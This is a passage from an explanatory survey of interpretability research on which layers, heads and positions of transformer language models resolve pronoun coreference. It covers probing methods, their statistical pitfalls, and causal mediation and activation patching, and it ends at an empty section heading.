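# Finding the layers where language models resolve coreference

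## What a coreference decision is and where in a model it could be made

Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a name and a later pronoun. The earlier expression is the pronoun's antecedent. Often grammar settles which antecedent a pronoun has. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, English pronouns generally agree with their antecedents in number, person and gender, so in a text about Maryam and her theorem, "she" is Maryam and "it" is the theorem. Grammar gives no help with the following two sentences, which come from Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*:

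- Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful.
- Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available.

Both men are singular and male, so "he" fits either. Readers decide using what they know about phone calls, where the caller may succeed or fail and the person called may be free or busy. The word that tells them which man is meant ("successful" or "available") is the cue. Two sentences that differ in one word or phrase and call for different answers form a minimal pair. Pairs that depend on knowledge of the world, like this one, are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A cue can also be grammatical. When Yamakoshi and colleagues changed "Paul" to "They", the verb alone gave the answer, because "weren't" points to the callers and "wasn't" to George.

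A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words, given other words. Its output doesn't directly show which person "he" refers to, so researchers use a stand-in, the coreference decision, which is the model's measurable preference for one antecedent or for the pronoun that fits one antecedent. They look inside the network for the source of that preference because the output alone is ambiguous. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps writing "he" for a technician. The model may have tracked the pronoun that the text used earlier for the technician, repeated the latest pronoun, or fallen back on a stereotype about technicians.

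### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. In their chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe a token's path through the layers as a residual stream, a running vector that every component takes its input from and adds its output to. An activation is any such vector at a given layer and token position.

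Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information between token positions. For the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $x_i$ with a learned matrix. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at others and takes a weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

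Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose $i$ is the position of "he". If the query at $i$ matches the key at "George" better than the key at "Paul", more of George's value than Paul's is added to the stream at "he". The cue could cause this by changing the query at the pronoun or the keys at the names, which are different mechanisms at different positions.

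The other component, the MLP (also called the feedforward layer), transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. If "available" affects the computation at another token, it does so through at least one attention head.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column per vocabulary item. This gives every token a raw score, its logit, and a softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities. The softmax divides all of them by the same total, which cancels when one compares two words:

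$$\log\frac{P(\text{George})}{P(\text{Paul})} = u_{\text{George}} - u_{\text{Paul}}$$

Researchers usually measure a coreference decision with this logit difference. It is zero when the model assigns both options equal probability, and it changes sign when the other option becomes more probable.

### Encoders and decoders

Transformers come in two main forms, and for a sentence like the one about Paul and George, the form limits where the decision can be made. In an encoder such as BERT, attention runs in both directions, so the activations at "he", "Paul" and "George" can all include information from "available", even though it comes later. The original English BERT has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and about 100 million parameters (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Its training procedure selected 15% of the tokens, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and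 had the network predict the originals from the words on both sides.

An encoder's vectors for earlier words can change when later words are added. *When Only Time Will Tell* (Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen, 2024) measured this in BERT by adding one word at a time to sentences, rerunning the model on each longer version, and recording how far the existing words' final-layer vectors moved. In one set of unambiguous sentences, the next word shifted a vector by a cosine distance of 0.38 on average (0 would mean no change of direction), the word after that by 0.09, and the seventh following word by 0.03. The paper studied ambiguities other than pronouns, but the ability to revise earlier words' vectors is general.

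A decoder such as GPT-2 predicts the next token from the earlier ones. To hide the answer during training, a mask sets every attention score for a later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Madureira and colleagues call the states of such a model static because the model computes each one once and keeps it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call left-to-right models the most common language models in use today, so this restriction applies to most of the models people now want to explain.

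Both sentences in the minimal pair begin "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't", so a decoder such as GPT-2 computes the same activations for those words in both, at every layer. Swapping the vector for "he" between the two sentences would therefore change nothing. The activations can first differ at the cue, so in GPT-2 the decision cannot be at the pronoun, although that is a reasonable place to look for it in BERT.

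The vector at "he" may still hold useful information. Jurafsky and Martin discuss a sentence that breaks off at "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", and suggest that the representation of "it" might have aspects of both the chicken and the road. Later tokens could then use this partial information or ignore it. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) calls these two options repair and reanalysis, for sentences whose grammatical structure becomes clear only late. A model performs repair if, from the disambiguating token onward, it relies on features computed earlier for a particular reading. It performs reanalysis if it relies only on neutral features, such as which words occurred, and works out the reading anew.

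Researchers who want a decoder to resolve a pronoun can put the cue before it, add a question after the sentence, or supply the text twice. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), a study of linguistic organization across layers, uses the third method with GPT-2 and three newer decoders. It takes activations only from the second copy, where every token comes after a full copy of the text, so the second "he" can draw on the first "available". However, a model may not process a repeated sentence the same way as a single one.

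### Three ways to measure the decision

One way is to hide the pronoun and score the candidate names in the gap. Yamakoshi and colleagues did this with encoders, on 200 sentence pairs. For a sentence $s_A$ whose correct referent is $N_A$, they computed

$$\frac{P(N_A \mid s_A)}{P(N_B \mid s_A)}$$

and did the same for its partner $s_B$, where $N_B$ is correct. When a noun phrase had several tokens, they averaged the log probabilities. Their strict criterion demands the right name in both sentences. The weak criterion demands only that the cue move the ratio in the right direction, so a model that favours Paul in both sentences, but less strongly after "available", passes. The choice makes an enormous difference: the largest ALBERT model, a relative of BERT, passed on 81.5% of the pairs by the weak criterion and 31.5% by the strict one. (People reached 94.1% on the strict one.) There is also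 a weakness that no criterion repairs. A name can win because it goes well with the words next to the gap, and Yamakoshi and colleagues themselves point out that "pie" beats "boat" before "was tasty" whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

Another way is to stop the text just before a pronoun and score the pronouns that could come next. This suits decoders, but the candidates must take different pronouns, so it would work for Paul and Mary but not for Paul and George. Trinley and colleagues use texts in which a technician appears with a pronoun before the final words "The technician said that". They then compare the log probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" and their inflected forms. They compare only pronouns because a word like "the" sometimes scores higher than any of them.

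A pronoun's score can depend on a noun that is not its antecedent. In *Incremental Processing of Principle B*, Davis (2022) tested four GPT-type models on sentences such as "Fred thought Kathy hated him" and "Mike thought Kevin hated him". English grammar rules out Kathy and Kevin as antecedents of "him", and in reading experiments the gender of that inner name generally does not affect how long people take to read the pronoun. Davis measured surprisal, the negative log probability of a word in its context. In all four models, the surprisal of "him" was lower when the inner name was a woman's. The models had evidently learned something of the grammatical rule, but the inner name still affected the score. A layer that changes this score therefore does not necessarily link "him" to Fred.

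The remaining option is to leave the pronoun in place and score continuations that fit only one reading. For example, one could add "The person who wasn't available was" after "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available" and compare the logits of the two names. Davis used a related test in which the pronoun comes first: after "While he was at work," a model should find "Fred" less surprising than "Keisha". In a decoder, the measurement should be made at the last token of the prompt. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains that this position has access to every earlier token and that the model predicts the next word from the final activation there. However, the model must also process the added words and produce a name, so a layer that affects the score may matter for answering questions in general.

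With names there is a further nuisance, because a model may simply find "Paul" likelier than "George". The minimal pair takes care of this. One computes the logit difference in the "available" sentence and subtracts the logit difference in the "successful" sentence:

$$\Delta = (u_{\text{George}} - u_{\text{Paul}})_{\text{available}} - (u_{\text{George}} - u_{\text{Paul}})_{\text{successful}}$$

Any constant preference for one name cancels out, leaving the effect of the cue. $\Delta$ is a numerical version of the weak criterion and has the same limitation, because it can be large even when the model gives the wrong answer to one of the two sentences.

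### Choosing a pronoun and interpreting one

Scoring the next pronoun measures production, or what someone would write next, while working out whom a given pronoun refers to is interpretation. People behave differently in the two tasks. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds on experiments in which people continue a short story. After "John infuriated Bill." they tend to write about John, who caused the event, and after "John praised Bill." they tend to write about Bill. If the experimenter supplies "He" as the first word of the next sentence, people choose the subject, John, more often. In the human data the paper cites, this shift was 16.8 percentage points after verbs like "infuriate" and 35.2 points after verbs like "praise".

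The explanation is that people take into account why the speaker used a pronoun at all, and speakers use pronouns more readily for subjects. Bayes' rule puts the two tasks into one equation:

$$P(\text{John} \mid \text{he}) = \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{John})\,P(\text{John})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{John})\,P(\text{John}) + P(\text{he} \mid \text{Bill})\,P(\text{Bill})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after "John praised Bill." speakers mention John next 30% of the time and Bill 70%. Suppose also that they say "he" in 80% of the mentions of John but only 40% of those of Bill. Then the chance that a given "he" means John is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%. This is 16 points higher than the chance that John is mentioned next, even though nobody's view of the event has changed. The increase comes from speakers using "he" more often for John than for Bill.

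A model's probability for "he" after "John praised Bill." is a single number that covers both John and Bill, so Lam and colleagues had to ask their models explicit questions. They tested four models with four prompt formats, and only six of the sixteen combinations showed a shift towards the subject like the human one. The shift was close to the human size in only one combination, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a yes/no question. So the format of the question partly determines whether a model seems to interpret pronouns as people do.

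The same distinction applies to the search for layers. An experiment that compares a model's scores for "he" and "she" finds components that help choose a pronoun, which may not be the ones that interpret a pronoun already in the text. Tests with masked names fall somewhere in between, because the mask removes the word whose interpretation is at issue. Davis acknowledges that scores cannot establish whether a model "interprets" a pronoun, and adds that experiments on people have the same problem, because reading times are only a proxy for which antecedents a reader considers.

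### What "where" means

A location inside a transformer is specified by its layer, token position and component, so a layer number alone is not enough. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) gives all three when it names heads 12 and 13 of layer 23 and examines their queries at the last token. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, a ten-token sentence passes through 120 combinations of layer and position, and at each one 12 attention heads and an MLP add their outputs to the residual stream.

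The layer number is also ambiguous. Components add to the residual stream, so what one of them writes at layer 6 can still be there at layer 9 even if no layer in between has acted on it. An experiment may report the layer where information about the antecedent first appears, the layer where another component uses it, or the layer where the output becomes fixed, and these can be three different layers.

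It helps to keep three questions separate. The first is whether the information can be read at a given location. To test this, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, to name the antecedent from the activations there. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports a similar gap in its full title: models can encode the direction of causation but fail to express it in their yes/no answers.

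To test whether the output depends on a location, one has to change the activation there and measure the effect on the score. Even a large effect may not show that the model resolves coreference at that location. For example, erasing the vector at "George" in an early layer makes it hard for the model to answer "George" simply because the name is lost. Conversely, Yamakoshi and colleagues warn that if several heads can each resolve coreference alone, changing any one of them has no effect, so testing heads one at a time will miss them all.

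To test whether changing the location controls the answer, the researcher takes an activation from the run on the "successful" sentence, puts it into the run on the "available" sentence (activation patching), and checks whether the answer moves from George to Paul. A specific change like this is stronger evidence than the effect of damaging the location, but it doesn't show that the location is the only one that gives control. Trinley and colleagues found three sets of directions in the activations of the same models, one for each of their three explanations of the technician's pronoun, and swapping any of them could flip the prediction.

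## Reading coreference from each layer, from 2019

In 2019 researchers began using probes to search BERT's layers for coreference. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual design for pairs of expressions, called edge probing. In the sentence about Paul's phone call, "George" and "he" form such a pair. The correct label is yes if the sentence ends in "available" and no if it ends in "successful".

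To probe one layer, a researcher does the following:

1. Run many sentences through the model and store the activations at that layer.
2. For each labelled pair, keep only the activations inside the two spans of text and discard the rest.
3. Reduce each span to one vector, using a weighted average whose weights the probe learns.
4. Join the two vectors and pass them through a small neural network that outputs the probability that the spans corefer.
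5. Adjust the probe's parameters until its probabilities fit the labels, while the language model's parameters stay fixed.
6. Score the probe on new sentences, then train a fresh probe on the next layer.

Write $h_i$ for the activation at token $i$, $B$ for a learned matrix and $w$ for a learned vector. The vector for a span $s$ and the probability $p$ for a pair are then

$$z_s = \sum_{i \in s} a_i B h_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(w \cdot B h_i), \qquad p = \sigma\big(f([z_1; z_2])\big)$$

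where $f$ is the small network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. With $y = 1$ for a coreferent pair and $y = 0$ otherwise, training minimises $-y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$.

The second step matters because the probe has no access to "available". If it still links "he" to George, the model must already have carried information from the cue into the vectors at "he" or "George".

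The labels came from OntoNotes, a corpus in which annotators marked expressions that corefer. Tenney and colleagues used all remaining pairs of mentions as negative examples. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of the probe's predicted pairs that are correct with the share of true pairs it finds. A probe on BERT-base scored 90.2 out of 100 when it could use a mixture of all layers, but a probe on the input embeddings, which identify the words without any information about the surrounding sentence, scored 74.9. So a good deal of ordinary coreference can be guessed from the words in the pair alone.

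On a balanced set of Winograd-style pairs, with sentences like the one about Paul and George, however, BERT-base reached only 54.9, against 54.3 from the embeddings alone. The 24-layer BERT-large reached 61.4 against 53.0, with an uncertainty of about 6 points either way. When a probing study from this period reports a layer for coreference, the layer is usually for the OntoNotes kind, so the result may not carry over to pronouns that depend on knowledge of the world.

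### Two summaries of the layers

Later in 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick used the same probe to ask where in BERT each kind of linguistic information sits. They summarised the answer in two ways. For the centre of gravity, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all layers and learns the weights $s_\ell$ during training. They are positive and sum to one. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

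$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad G = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

Layer 0 is the input embedding, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\gamma$ is a learned scale.

The expected layer needs a series of probes. Probe 0 has only the embeddings, probe 1 has the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the difference between neighbouring scores, and the expected layer averages the layer numbers using those gains as weights:

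$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}_\ell - \mathrm{Score}_{\ell-1}, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

In an invented example with a three-layer model, the learned weights for layers 0 to 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the centre of gravity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0. The cumulative probes score 75, 85, 89 and 90, so the gains are 10, 4 and 1, and the expected layer is (10 + 8 + 3) / 15 = 1.4. The two numbers differ because a probe with access to every layer may rely heavily on layer 3, even though adding layer 1 alone gives most of the improvement.

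Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported an expected layer of about 9.5 and a centre of gravity of about 15.8 for coreference in BERT-large, which has 24 layers. Parts of speech had the earliest expected layer, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and then coreference. Older language software ran its stages in roughly this order, so the researchers concluded that BERT had rediscovered the classical pipeline.

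Both summaries are averages, so they can fall on a layer that contributes little. If half of the gain came at layer 2 and half at layer 17, the expected layer would be 9.5.

### An attention head that points to antecedents

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tried a more direct method that needs no trained probe. They tested each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base on mentions that have an antecedent. They took the word that the mention's main word attends to most as the head's guess, and counted it correct if it was the main word of one of the mention's antecedents. They scored the heads on CoNLL-2012, a standard coreference dataset, after cutting its documents to 128 tokens.

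The best was head 4 in layer 5. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses for it and for three simple baselines.

| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Proper names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

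A single head that nobody trained for coreference, head 5-4, came within four points of a hand-written system. But that system's rules are crude. It looks for matching words, then for agreement in number, gender and person, and otherwise takes the nearest mention. Head 5-4 did worse than this system on pronouns, so its score is not evidence that it can choose between Paul and George. The scoring is also generous, because it counts an earlier "he" in the same chain as a correct antecedent.

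The head's position at layer 5 of 12 is compatible with the probing results, which point to later layers, because the head's output stays in the residual stream and may be easier to read several layers later. The attention weight measures only how much the head takes from a position, and Clark and colleagues did not switch the head off to test whether BERT's predictions change.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe

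A probe with enough parameters and training data can learn a task for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

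They tested the idea on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% accurate on the random one, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task but only 71.2% accurate on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave better selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. They did not test coreference, but the same concern applies, because a probe can memorise that "she" often goes with "Mary". The embedding baseline of 74.9 accounts for some of this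 memorisation.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agreed that probing needs baselines but objected that the control task looks nothing like language. The task always gives "love" the same label, for example, even though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender trains a probe on a small portion of the data and uses its predictions to encode the labels in the next portion, which takes more bits when the predictions are wrong. The sender then retrains the probe on both portions and continues to the end of the data. The code for a layer is short if the probe can learn quickly from that layer's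 activations and long if it has to memorise the labels.

### Different models and different sentences

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, applied this measure separately to every layer of BERT and two relatives of the same size, XLNet and ELECTRA. They reported compression, the length of the code without any activations divided by the length with them:

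$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{code length}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $K$ is the number of possible labels. Coreference has two labels, so encoding the labels of the 207,830 training pairs takes 207,830 bits without a model. With the activations from BERT's layer 9, it takes about 45,000 bits, a compression of 4.58. The results for selected layers were as follows.

| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
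|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.74 | 3.11 | 3.59 | 3.95 | 4.43 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 4.32 | 4.09 |
| XLNet | 2.65 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 3.95 | 3.93 | 3.97 | 3.78 | 3.50 | 2.82 |
| ELECTRA | 2.73 | 3.23 | 3.57 | 4.29 | 5.06 | 5.44 | 5.88 | 5.68 | 4.76 |

All three models lose some coreference information in their last layers. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. BERT and XLNet must identify individual words at the top layers, while ELECTRA learns to spot words that another network has replaced, a task for which context stays useful. Further training can also change which layer is best for coreference. After the researchers trained BERT and XLNet to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best layer was 8 in BERT and 7 in XLNet.

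The same paper found a fault in the mixing weights used to calculate the centre of gravity. If one layer's vectors are a tenth as long as another's, they need ten times the weight to contribute equally, so a large weight may only compensate for short vectors. XLNet's embedding vectors are far shorter than those in its later layers. Fayyaz and colleagues think this misled Toshniwal and colleagues, who concluded in 2020 that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference. The problem is milder in BERT, whose vectors have similar lengths in every layer.

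The expected layer depends on which sentences are in the dataset. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted BERT-base's test examples by context length, the distance from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one. When they included examples with longer contexts, the expected layer for coreference rose. For the same model, the expected layer will therefore be higher on a dataset full of distant antecedents than on one where the antecedent is usually a few words away. By varying the mix of context lengths for seven linguistic tasks, they could produce 196 different orderings of the tasks.

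Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, used the published results to test the claimed ordering statistically. Across the eight tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with the pipeline order (0.933), but the centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.319, which is compatible with chance. They also found that the largest gain from adding a layer came within the first four layers for every task. For coreference, this is well below the expected layer of 9.5.

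Their explanation is that gains on the later tasks are more spread out across layers. If each of BERT-large's 24 layers added the same small gain, the expected layer would be 12.5, although no layer would matter more than the others. So a task that improves gradually gets a higher expected layer than one that is nearly solved after layer 1. Niu and colleagues concluded that coreference and the other two most semantic tasks could not be localised from these data. They also called averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy, because layers have an order but no fixed distance between them.

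Some scores fell when the probe was given one more layer of the model as input. The probe could still use all the earlier layers, so the information cannot have disappeared. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attributed the drops to overfitting. Niu and colleagues replied that, if so, the scores measure the probe's ability to generalise as well as the model's knowledge.

Niu and colleagues let a probe choose both the layer and the token position for each sentence on ten other linguistic tasks, and trained it with 20 random seeds. The preferred layer varied a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks, and could also change with the seed. The preferred token position varied less. For example, a probe for tense attended to the verb at nearly every layer. If coreference behaves the same way, it may be easier to determine whether a probe should read the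 pronoun, the names or the cue than which layer it should read.

### Removing what a probe can read

None of these repairs to probing touches the question of whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues took this up in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to read a property and then deleted from each activation the component along the direction $w$ that the probe relied on:

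$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Another probe may still recover the property from a different direction, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe could. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations and compared the drop in performance with the drop from deleting the same number of random directions.

The properties were grammatical labels, such as parts of speech, and types of named entity. A probe's accuracy in reading a property poorly predicted how much removing that property harmed BERT's predictions. A layer with excellent probing accuracy for coreference might likewise contribute nothing to the choice of antecedent. The removal test is also imperfect, because deletion can take away other information that lies along the same directions and leaves behind anything that only a nonlinear probe could read.

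Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that, across 32 newer models, the accuracy of syntactic probes did not predict how well the models did on minimal pairs testing grammar (cited in Chen and Chin, 2026, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*).

One can also push the activation along a direction instead of deleting it. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for properties such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. They moved the activation along each probe's direction and recorded whether the model then assigned more or less blame. As controls, they made equally large pushes in a random direction and in the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. If either control had the same effect as the real direction, the effect could not be due to the property. The study was about moral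 judgment, but one could run the same checks on a probe for antecedents.

### English and French readers

A conference abstract by Schulz, *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, compares language model layers with human readers. It is undated, but its newest references are from 2025. The test sentences resemble "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home." English readers tend to take "he" to be the pilot, the subject, while French readers of the equivalent sentence tend to choose the engineer, the object.

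Schulz ran 16 such sentences through English BERT and their French counterparts through CamemBERT, a French encoder with the same number of layers. No trained probe was involved. The measure was the cosine similarity between the pronoun's vector and each noun's vector, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way:

$$b = \cos(h_{\text{he}}, h_{\text{engineer}}) - \cos(h_{\text{he}}, h_{\text{pilot}})$$

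A positive $b$ means the pronoun is closer to the object. At each layer, Schulz correlated $b$ with the proportion of people who chose the object, pooling the two languages. The correlation was 0.50 at layer 1, fell to 0.06 at layer 3 and reached −0.43 at layer 7. It then rose to between 0.71 and 0.75 at layers 9 to 11, and was about zero at layer 12. Schulz concludes that the models' agreement with readers peaks in the upper-middle layers, where earlier probing had placed coreference.

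A difference between the two models could produce these correlations by itself. French readers choose the object more often on the whole. If CamemBERT's vectors happen to give a higher $b$ than BERT's at some layer, for whatever reason, the French points will be higher on both measures and the pooled correlation will be positive. This requires no agreement about individual sentences. Suppose that within each language $b$ has no relation to the readers' choices, and that the French and English averages are $g$ standard deviations apart on both measures (using the spread within a language). With equal numbers of sentences the pooled correlation is

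$$r = \frac{(g/2)^2}{(g/2)^2 + 1}$$

A gap of 2 standard deviations gives 0.50, and a gap of 3.5 gives 0.75. The small p-values in the abstract do not rule this out, because they are evidence only that the pooled correlation is not zero.

Two results add to the suspicion. The correlation is already 0.50 after a single layer, which is surprisingly early for a preference that supposedly depends on discourse. It also swings from −0.43 at layer 7 to 0.71 at layer 9, which could happen if the two models' averages simply changed places. Schulz also fitted mixed-effects models, a form of regression for grouped data, and reports that they support the pattern. These regressions would address the objection if they included language as a predictor, but it is unclear from the abstract whether they did. Calculating the correlation within each language would be a simpler check. One could also run both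 languages through a single multilingual model, which Schulz suggests as future work.

### The trouble with a single peak

Any set of layer scores has a highest value, so a researcher can always name a peak layer. Chen and Chin show how little that name may mean. They worked with 13 decoders of 1 to 27 billion parameters and trained probes to recover how far apart two words are in a sentence's grammatical tree. They then applied these probes to questions such as:

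- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The tree distance between "what" and the person eating is the same in the "see", "expect" and "think" questions. Chen and Chin measured how much the probe's distance between those words nevertheless grew from the "see" question to each of the other two. The two increases peaked at different layers in all 13 models, although one would expect them to peak at about the same depth because they share a probe, a word pair and a baseline.

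Chen and Chin call reporting only the peak opportunistic. They instead report the fraction of layers at which an effect goes in the predicted direction, after correcting for the number of tests. Their activation-patching experiment required choosing a layer, so they used the probe results to choose it before any patching effect could influence the choice, and included the layers on either side.

In the coreference scores from Fayyaz and colleagues, BERT and XLNet both have their highest compression at layer 9. The layers within 5% of each model's maximum are 8 to 10 for BERT, 10 and 11 for ELECTRA, and 4 to 10 for XLNet. Layer 9 is thus a fair summary for BERT, but XLNet's compression stays close to its maximum across more than half the network.

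## The first causal tests on pronouns, 2020

In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) changed activations instead of reading them, because probing doesn't show whether a model uses the information. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Judea Pearl, who studies causal inference, illustrated it in 2001 with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator.

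In a language model, the cause is an edit to the text, the outcome is a score computed from the output, and the mediator can be any component, such as an attention head. Researchers can easily run the same model on both versions of a sentence and set the value of any component, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

### One sentence, four runs

The main pronoun example is the unfinished sentence "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The stereotype that nurses are women favours the nurse. Vig and colleagues measured the model's bias as a ratio of probabilities:

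$$y = \frac{P(\text{was screaming} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{was caring} \mid \text{text})}$$

For a continuation of several tokens, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A value of $y$ below 1 means the model gives the continuation about the nurse a higher probability. They then changed "she" to "he". If the model associates farmers with men and nurses with women, "was screaming" should become relatively more probable, so $y$ should rise.

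Let $z$ be the component under study. Three effects describe its part in the change:

- The total effect (TE) is the change in $y$ when "he" replaces "she" and everything in the model responds.
- The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change in $y$ when "he" replaces "she" but $z$ keeps its value from the "she" run.
- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change in $y$ when the text still contains "she" but $z$ takes its value from the "he" run.

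$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{he}}}{y_{\text{she}}} - 1, \qquad \mathrm{NDE} = \frac{y_{\text{he},\,z_{\text{she}}}}{y_{\text{she}}} - 1, \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = \frac{y_{\text{she},\,z_{\text{he}}}}{y_{\text{she}}} - 1$$

Vig and colleagues expressed the effects as proportional changes in $y$ because $y$ varies a lot from sentence to sentence. They computed the effects for each sentence and then averaged them.

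Suppose $z$ is the set of attention weights that one head uses at the pronoun, and the four possible runs give these invented values:

| Pronoun in the text | Run that supplies the head's weights | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| she | she | 0.5 |
| he | he | 2.0 |
| she | he | 0.8 |
| he | she | 1.6 |

The total effect is 2.0 / 0.5 − 1 = 3.0. The indirect effect through the head is 0.8 / 0.5 − 1 = 0.6, and the direct effect, which bypasses the head, is 1.6 / 0.5 − 1 = 2.2. So this head alone can produce a fifth of the total effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to 2.8. The remaining 0.2 comes from an interaction, in which the head's new weights have a slightly larger effect when the rest of the model is also processing "he".

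### The same procedure under its present name

Measuring the indirect effect is what researchers now call activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026), a project to explain such methods to non-experts, describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three passes through the model. In the nurse example the passes are:

1. Run the model on the source text, with "he", and store the activation of interest.
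2. Run it on the base text, with "she", and record the output.
3. Run it on the base text again, but overwrite the activation with the stored one. Let all later computation proceed from there, and compare the output with the one from step 2.

A study usually repeats step 3 for every layer, position or head in turn, and over many pairs of sentences.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as names for this procedure. Only some authors use them interchangeably. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Meng and colleagues introduced the name causal tracing in 2022 for a version that corrupts one of the runs with random noise. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of these methods, proposes treating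 "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms and classes noise as an ablation, an intervention that damages an activation. Noise or zeros can give the model activations unlike any it normally produces, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). An activation taken from a real sentence is one the model does compute, although it may not fit the rest of the base run.

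The head's score also depends on which run is the base. In the invented example, moving the head's weights from the "he" run into the "she" run raises $y$ from 0.5 to 0.8, and the reverse patch lowers it from 2.0 to 1.6. Divided by the original 0.5, the first change is 0.6 and the second is 0.8. The difference of 0.2 is again the interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general for a transformer. The paper uses a different naming convention, in which the second quantity is the natural indirect effect and the one Vig and colleagues measured is the pure indirect effect.

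### WinoBias and Winogender

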